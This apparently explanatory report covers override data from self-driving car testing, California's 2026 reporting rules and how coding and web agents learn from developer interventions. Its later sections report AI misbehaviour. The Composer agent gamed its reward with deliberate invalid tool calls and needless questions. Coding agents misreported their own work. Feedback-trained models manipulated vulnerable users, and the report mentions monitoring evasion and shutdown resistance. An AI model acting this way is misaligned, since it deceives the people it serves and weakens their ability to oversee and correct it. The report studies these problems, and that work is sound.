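*Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* covers the causes and trends of about 39,000 disengagements over 14 million miles from 2019 to 2022, an average of one every 359 miles. Waymo and Cruise, the two leaders in 2020, each reported nearly 30,000 miles per disengagement. The industry average therefore mainly reflects the companies with the most disengagements, which may drive few of the miles.

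An earlier peer-reviewed analysis, by Banerjee and colleagues in 2018, examined 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents involving 144 cars. It attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine learning systems that perceive the surroundings and decide what to do. There was one accident for every 127 disengagements, but this ratio isn't the risk that a disengagement leads to a crash, because accidents can also happen without anyone taking over, such as when a self-driving car is hit from behind while waiting at a light.

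A disengagement is an override only when a person initiates it, and these can be the minority. In its first report, for 2014 and 2015, Google's self-driving project (now Waymo) listed 341 disengagements. In 272 of them the software detected a fault and handed over control, and in the other 69 the driver stepped in for safety. An algorithm that treated all 341 as human objections would have misclassified about four fifths of them. The proportion differs between companies and has surely changed since, so a learner needs a record of whether the driver or the software initiated each disengagement.

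A disengagement can also cause a crash. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign less than 2.5 seconds after its automated system shut itself down. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) attributes the shutdown to a harmless rounding discrepancy that the software could mistake for an error in the car's position. The shutdown left less time than many drivers need to take over. A yearly total of disengagements would count it the same as a driver's cautious tap on the brake.

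Disengagement rates also did little to predict Cruise's later problems. In 2020, Cruise averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement, almost as many as Waymo. In August 2023, its driverless cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections. That October, one of them struck a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged the person 20 feet. Cruise lost its permit, partly over claims that it had misrepresented the crash to the DMV, and never returned to driverless service. A rate measured with a safety driver on board doesn't measure what a car does after a collision when nobody can take over. Still, one company's history can't prove that disengagement rates are useless as predictors, especially when three years separate the rate from the events.

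### Simulating what would have happened without the takeover

If the driver takes over and brakes and there is no crash, nobody knows whether the takeover was necessary, because the car might have stopped in time by itself.

Companies use simulation to estimate whether a takeover prevented a collision. They load the recorded scene up to the takeover, let the car's software continue driving, and check whether the car hits anything. Google did this for the 69 safety takeovers in its first report, and the simulated car made contact with something in 13 of them. By that estimate, about four out of five of these takeovers prevented no collision, though some may have prevented other dangerous behaviour.

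Waymo's fuller 2020 study, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, by Schwall and colleagues, covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver. It lists every contact with another road user or object, however minor. Of the 47 contacts, 18 really happened and 29 happened only in simulations of what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Eight of the 47 set off an airbag or would have been expected to. Schwall and colleagues expected none to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, and they found that another road user had made an error in nearly every case.

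Without the simulations, the study would have missed more than 60% of these contacts. A company that looked only at its crash record would have credited its software with avoiding collisions that its drivers had prevented.

The simulation's weak point is predicting how other drivers would have reacted. After the takeover, the simulated car moves differently from the real one, so the other drivers' recorded movements no longer fit. Small assumptions about their reactions can determine the outcome.

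Suppose that a test car wrongly stops in its lane, and the safety driver takes over and drives on. Another car was 40 metres behind, travelling at 15 metres a second. If that driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the distance needed to stop is

$$15\,t+\frac{15^2}{2\times6}=15\,t+18.75,$$

where $t$ is the reaction time in seconds. With a reaction time of 1 second, the car behind needs about 34 metres and there is no contact. With 1.5 seconds, it needs about 41 metres and hits the test car at roughly 4 metres a second. Half a second in the model of a stranger's reactions determines whether the takeover counts as having prevented a crash.

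This makes simulation useful to engineers, who can try many reaction times and see how often the outcome changes. It is less suitable for filtering public reports, because the company being judged also builds the simulator.

### The measures that replace disengagements

California adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV explains that it no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful measure of safety. It accepted companies' argument that drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons, and that other measures are more directly linked to safety. The argument is sound within limits, although it came from companies that the disengagement counts had made look bad.

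Three new monthly reports take the place of the yearly one. Companies must start filing them 120 days after the rules take effect.

| Measure | What a company must report | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Bad decisions by a system that is working as designed |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves it or drives it, on site or remotely | Stops that end after a remote worker gives advice |
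| Hard braking | A test car slows sharply on a road with a limit of at least 35 miles an hour | Braking just below the threshold, or a failure to brake at all |

The change in the first row matters most for anyone who wants to learn from overrides, because the best part of the old reports was the takeovers that recorded a person's view that a working car was about to do the wrong thing. Suppose a car sees a cyclist, wrongly predicts that the cyclist will wait, and starts to turn. The safety driver brakes. Nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, so the company could reasonably decide that it has no system failure to report. The rule's definition also covers cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and a strict regulator might include some errors of judgement.

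The California DMV's new rule closes one loophole by requiring companies to report every system failure, whatever outcome their simulations predict, so they can no longer use the option in the last row of the reporting table for these failures.

Reports of immobilisations fill a gap, since the DMV previously learned of stranded cars from social media and the news. But whether a stop counts as an immobilisation depends on how it ends. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more as traffic signals went dark. According to the California State Assembly, the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. If a car did that without anyone driving it, its stop wouldn't count, however long it had blocked the road. A car stranded at the kerb doesn't count either, because it isn't in a travel lane.

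Braking counts as hard if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Hard braking is worth tracking because 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, and federal regulators investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking. Companies must also report what the car was braking for, including "no recognized object", which should help distinguish braking for a phantom obstacle from braking for a child running into the road.

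A fixed threshold can still reward less safe driving. A car going 35 miles an hour stops in about 20.4 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and that braking has to be reported. Braking at 4.9 metres per second squared doesn't have to be reported, but the car needs about 25 metres to stop. If a company tuned its software to stay below the threshold, its cars would look smoother but travel 4.6 metres farther before stopping in an emergency. A car that never detects the obstacle generates no braking event.

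California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying to run a service to submit 12 months of data on braking events. It must also report system failures if its cars need a person ready to take over, or immobilisations if they don't. In the second case, the required list therefore doesn't include takeovers by the company's safety drivers, though the department can ask for more information.

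All three measures may miss some dangerous driving. A driverless car that enters a closed lane and keeps going isn't immobilised, may not brake hard, and has no test driver to take over. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from state freeways after its robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Under the new rules, police can now issue notices when a car breaks traffic law, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes powers to limit where a fleet may drive without suspending its permit.

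### Help from people who don't drive

Driverless cars still get help from people. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, which are spreading to 15 US cities and more, keep encountering situations their software isn't prepared for. A car can then contact a *remote assistant*, who looks at the scene and gives information or a new goal, such as a different route around a blocked street, while the car's software continues to drive. A *remote driver* instead does some or all of the driving in real time from another location.

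Advice of this kind isn't quite an override. An assistant who answers a car's question is closer to someone a robot asks for help before it makes a mistake. An assistant who gives the car a new goal replaces its plan but leaves the steering to the software, as in some kinds of shared autonomy. Assistants must also be able to immobilise the car, which fully counts as a stop.

In California, remote drivers need a permit and a clean driving record. The DMV dropped its plan to require permits for remote assistants because they don't drive and often change jobs. Assistants still need training and a driving licence, but the licence can be foreign, so they can work outside the United States.

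The new reports don't require companies to say how often remote assistants help. A company has to mention remote assistance only when it describes what it tried before someone had to move a stuck car. The public therefore has few figures, and most come from the companies or from days when things went wrong. Cruise said in November 2023 that its cars started a remote assistance session every four to five miles, often before it was clear that they needed help. That is roughly 6,000 times as often as the disengagements it had reported for 2020. The ratio gives an idea of how much human help a disengagement rate can leave out, but it doesn't measure concealment, because the two numbers measure different things in different years.

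During the blackout, many cars needed human help at once. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

Remote assistance also complicates learning. If a log records that the car got round the roadworks but omits the remote assistant's advice, the software appears to have made the assistant's decision. Similarly, if a log omits a person's intervention, a robot's push can appear to have left a mug upright. To tell whether the car is becoming more independent, engineers need to log the advice and measure how often the car succeeds without it.

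### A company judged by its override count

A company whose reputation depends on its disengagement rate is like a robot penalized for each takeover. Consumer Watchdog used Nuro's figures to argue against a ballot measure backed by Uber, so a bad rate can do harm.

Like the robot, the company can lower its count by doing the task better. It can also avoid the difficult parts. Kendall and colleagues worried that their car would learn to avoid turning across traffic, and a company can similarly choose easy roads or do its hardest testing in another state. Finally, it can keep overrides out of the count by classifying them as routine or by having remote assistants do what safety drivers used to do. The disengagement reports can't show how often companies have done any of this on purpose. Most of these choices also have innocent explanations, and a driverless service has to replace safety drivers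 with remote assistants anyway.

The comparison fails in several places because a company has more ways to evade supervision than a robot does. A robot arm can at most hide from its supervisor, while a company hires and trains its supervisors and tells them when to step in. A company can also argue for a different measure, as California's companies successfully did, whereas none of the learning agents in the penalty experiments could rewrite its own reward.

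But a company also has reasons not to hide its mistakes, because it still has to deal with the crashes, lawsuits and lost permits that follow, as Cruise did. The override signal was the only feedback RLIF's lander received.

The most useful difference between a company and a robot that learns from a takeover penalty is that the company can keep two sets of records. It can report 10 takeovers to the state and give its engineers all 100, with video and the driver's comments, so its cars can learn from events that never affect its public score. The robot is scored by the same penalty it learns from, so anything that improves its score by hiding an override also prevents it from learning from that override.

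## How far the findings apply to software agents built on language models

A coding agent is a language model that can read a developer's files, edit them and run commands. Developers often override these agents by interrupting a task, rejecting an edit or rewriting the agent's code by hand. Some companies now train their models on these overrides, so whether an agent should ignore, learn from or predict them matters for software too.

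### What a log of the override contains

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent starts deleting the test. A full record of the override would have the same five parts as the robot arm's, but how many survive depends on what the developer does:

| What the developer does | Steps before | Intended action | Moment of override | Correction | Handback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
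| Interrupts and types an instruction | Yes | Sometimes incomplete | Yes | In words only | Yes |
| Rejects the proposed edit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if they explain | If the session continues |
| Rewrites the code in an editor | Yes | Yes | Often lost | Only with a record of the edited code | Often lost |
| Closes the session | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | None |

When a person overrides a robot, the action the robot was about to take can easily go unrecorded. A coding agent writes out its edits and commands as text, so its intended action is usually in the log. The person's correction is more likely to be missing. A developer who interrupts and types "leave the tests alone" has set a limit without showing the right fix. If the developer just closes the session, the log contains no correction and may not even show that they objected, because satisfied developers close sessions too.

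For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes where a developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. In about 91% of these episodes, the conversation doesn't show whether anyone fixed the problem. In the other 1,504, the agent fixed the problem after a complaint 91% of the time, and the developer took over 5.5% of the time. The true share of takeovers is probably higher, because the researchers could count only those that developers mentioned in the chat.

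Records of the saved code fill part of the gap. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions and linked them to the code that developers finally kept, recording who wrote each line. About 59% of the agents' code survived. Developers deleted another 30%, and the agents overwrote 8% themselves. Developers replaced only the remaining 3% or so with their own code, so most of the rejected code has no direct correction to copy.

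### How often developers step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asks for permission before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%.

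Experienced users probably interrupt more because they approve fewer actions individually. A new user can block a bad command by refusing permission, whereas someone who approves everything automatically has to interrupt it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave early, so the trend doesn't prove that individuals change their behavior.

Anthropic's model also sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves. A learner that penalised every interruption would therefore sometimes penalise good work, as it would if it penalised a self-driving car whenever the driver took over to make a turn.

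Interruptions are also only a small part of the feedback. Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected after it had finished in 45.7% of turns. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, but Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with the agent asking in only about 3% of turns. The data used by Baumann and colleagues come from developers who chose to publish their sessions, which may explain some of the difference.

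For software agents too, the absence of an objection is weak evidence of approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve many actions stop checking them closely. Baumann and colleagues' data suggest a similar problem. Developers kept 65% of what agents produced when agents wrote practically all the saved code, compared with 56% when people and agents wrote it together. But an automatic checker found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines when agents wrote practically all the code, compared with 0.15 when the work was shared. The projects may have differed in other ways, but a learner that treated all kept code as good would copy those flaws.

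### Predicting when someone will step in on the web

A web agent clicks and types on websites for its user. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 tasks with such an agent, such as finding a flight within a budget. Participants stepped in to correct errors, to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, and to get past menus or captchas that the agent couldn't handle.

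Some people stepped in late and finished the task themselves, while others made a quick correction and let the agent continue. The researchers left one group out of the prediction experiment because it hardly ever intervened.

The researchers then trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene:

| Predictor | Correct steps | F1 score for interventions |
|---|---|---|
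| Always predicts an intervention | 14.7% | 0.257 |
| Never predicts one | 85.3% | 0 |
| Gemma 27B before training | 23.9% | 0.264 |
| Gemma 27B after training | 85.3% | 0.302 |

Web users seem to be as hard to predict as robot operators. Training raised Gemma's accuracy at predicting interventions by 61 percentage points, but only to the level of a rule that never predicts one. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is more informative than accuracy here, was only slightly better than that of a rule that predicts an intervention every time. Even this advantage is uncertain, because the test set had only 251 steps and about 37 interventions.

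The predictor may still be useful. Guo and colleagues built it into a web agent that asks the user only when an intervention seems likely. Sixteen people rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier version, but only four of the 16 had used both. Some of the improvement may also come from asking less often. Comparing the agent with a version that asks equally often but at random moments would show how much the predictions contribute.

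### Copying what the developer wrote instead

An agent that writes text can learn to prevent a mistake even from a late correction, which is a big advantage over a robot arm. A late correction teaches the arm only to recover, but when a developer replaces a bad line of code, the new line shows what the agent should have written.

Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, used this to train a code completion model at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. When the model makes a suggestion, their software records the code before and after the cursor. Once the developer has finished working there, it treats whatever is now between those two pieces as the correct completion. Another language model then trims this text to what the developer needed at the time of the suggestion.

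Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the model probably made fewer or shorter suggestions. This is an improvement if the model left out useless suggestions, but a model can also raise its acceptance rate by avoiding hard cases.

Dong and colleagues included training examples that taught their model to suggest nothing, and found that too many of these made it "lazy". With 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten with code worked best. Training a model to copy examples doesn't penalise rejected suggestions, but a poor mix of examples can still produce an agent that does too little. Dong and colleagues also warn that a developer's final code may be a quick compromise.

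If the correction exists only in words, a learner can use the model's own understanding of the complaint. Suppose a user asks for a one-word answer, gets a whole sentence and objects. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares how likely the model finds each word of its answer with and without the objection:

$$\log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})-\log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

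Here $x$ is the request, $o$ is the objection, $y_i$ is one word or part of a word, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it. If the objection lowers the probability of continuing after the first word from 0.8 to 0.08, the continuation gets a score of about −2.3. The first word scores close to 0 if its probability hardly changes. The method can therefore locate the mistake within the answer, which a plain penalty can't do. But it depends on the model interpreting the objection correctly and on the user being right.

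Even a clear objection may apply only to the present task. A developer who says "leave the tests alone" during one task may want new tests in a later one. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one reply can call for several changes that apply in different situations, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change.

### Training on live reactions

A company could avoid experimenting on its customers by training agents against simulated users, but these have the same weakness as simulated robot supervisors. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) shows why recordings of real users aren't enough on their own. If the original developer complained about an early commit, the recorded complaint no longer fits when a new agent doesn't commit early.

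Their simulator instead models what the developer wanted and what led to each request. To test it, they replayed 89 sessions with two versions of an agent, one told to repeat the actions that the real developer had objected to and one told to avoid them. A good simulator should lead to a higher score for the second version. Theirs did so in 66.3% of comparisons, but three others did so in only 51 to 56%, where 50% is chance. In about half of the replays, even the best simulator asked for work that the real developer had never requested.

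*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its completion model on the suggestions users accept and reject. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor later applied a similar approach to its coding agent, Composer. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), the company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it on standard tests and can release a new version every five hours.

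In a comparative test with real users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are small, but Cursor can repeat the process several times a day. Twice, Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work.

In the first case, Cursor discarded examples where its agent, Composer, made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Ordinary training can produce this behaviour without any planning, although Jackson and colleagues write that Composer did it "deliberately".

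Suppose that the model has only two choices, a broken call with probability $p$ and a valid one. A policy-gradient update changes the log-odds of the broken call in proportion to

$$p\,(1-p)\,\big(A_{\text{broken}}-A_{\text{valid}}\big),$$

where $A$ is the average advantage of each choice, meaning how much better it did than expected. Discarding an example has the same effect as giving it an advantage of 0. If valid calls on a hard task average −0.5, the difference is +0.5, so broken calls become more common although none of them ever earns a reward. If broken calls instead count as failures with an advantage of −1, the difference is −0.5 and they become rarer. Cursor's solution was to count them as negative examples.

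In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

An agent can keep asking questions indefinitely. If an edit that the user keeps scores +1, a rejected edit scores −1 and a question scores 0, an edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected score of −0.2. The agent therefore does better to ask. If the chance is still below 50% after the user answers, the agent does better to ask again.

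### Which robot results carry over

Composer's questions are a form of idle avoidance, like that of the simulated car that never left its starting point, but they occurred in a product with real users. A question also hands some of the work back to the user, so the same reward can encourage an agent both to avoid rejections and to seek help. The broken calls are closer to evasion because, although users could see them, they kept failures out of the training data.

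The finding that overrides don't affect what a Q-learning agent learns doesn't carry over to agents built on language models, because developers usually train these models with policy-gradient methods. Leike and colleagues classify these methods as not safely interruptible, though they say a simple modification can sometimes fix this.

Q-learning wouldn't solve the problem by itself either. When a developer rejects an edit, the log normally contains the agent's proposed edit, followed by the rejection. Rejection is then part of the learner's environment, so even Q-learning adapts to it, as in Langlois and Everitt's analysis of the whisky test.

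Rewarding an agent for finished work can also encourage it to rely on people to fix its mistakes. If a coding agent earns a reward whenever the tests pass, even when a developer fixed the hardest bug, training may reinforce the agent's earlier mistakes along with its good work. As with robots, the designer needs to record which work the agent did and which a person did, and test the agent without help.

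Late feedback may become a bigger problem. Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before anyone checks. They think the feedback will then be clearer because the user will judge a complete result, but a single judgment on hours of work doesn't show which step was wrong.

### What a language model can do that a robot arm can't

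The robots learned about their supervisors only through training in the experiments. A language model has already been trained on text about code review, monitoring and off switches, and its instructions may describe who checks its work. It can therefore take overrides into account in its plans even if they don't affect its reward. This weakens the approach of making agents ignorant of overrides, even if someone finds a policy-gradient method with the same guarantee as Q-learning.

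A coding agent also writes the report that its supervisor reads. In 22.6% of the episodes in Tang and colleagues' data, the agent misreported its own work, for example by saying that a feature worked when it didn't. Problems became less frequent overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but false reports made up a growing share of them. The researchers suggest that training may reward answers that sound complete. Whether or not anyone intends it to, a false report can prevent an override, much as a robot arm can by hiding a miss.

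Training on user feedback can also make a model persuade people instead of helping them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

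Baumann and colleagues report that the research group Transluce found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of the *SWE-chat* sessions, which come from real use. This doesn't show that penalties for overrides caused the evasion. Researchers have also reported language models resisting shutdown in experiments, but they disagree about whether the cause is a drive to keep running or conflicting instructions.

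It is also hard to tell whether an agent that asks for help is uncertain, because an agent that asks for another reason would look the same in a log. In the off-switch game, a robot defers because it doesn't know what the person wants. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, though the company cautions that it may not ask at the right moments. Composer, however, asked more questions because edits could lower its reward and questions could not.
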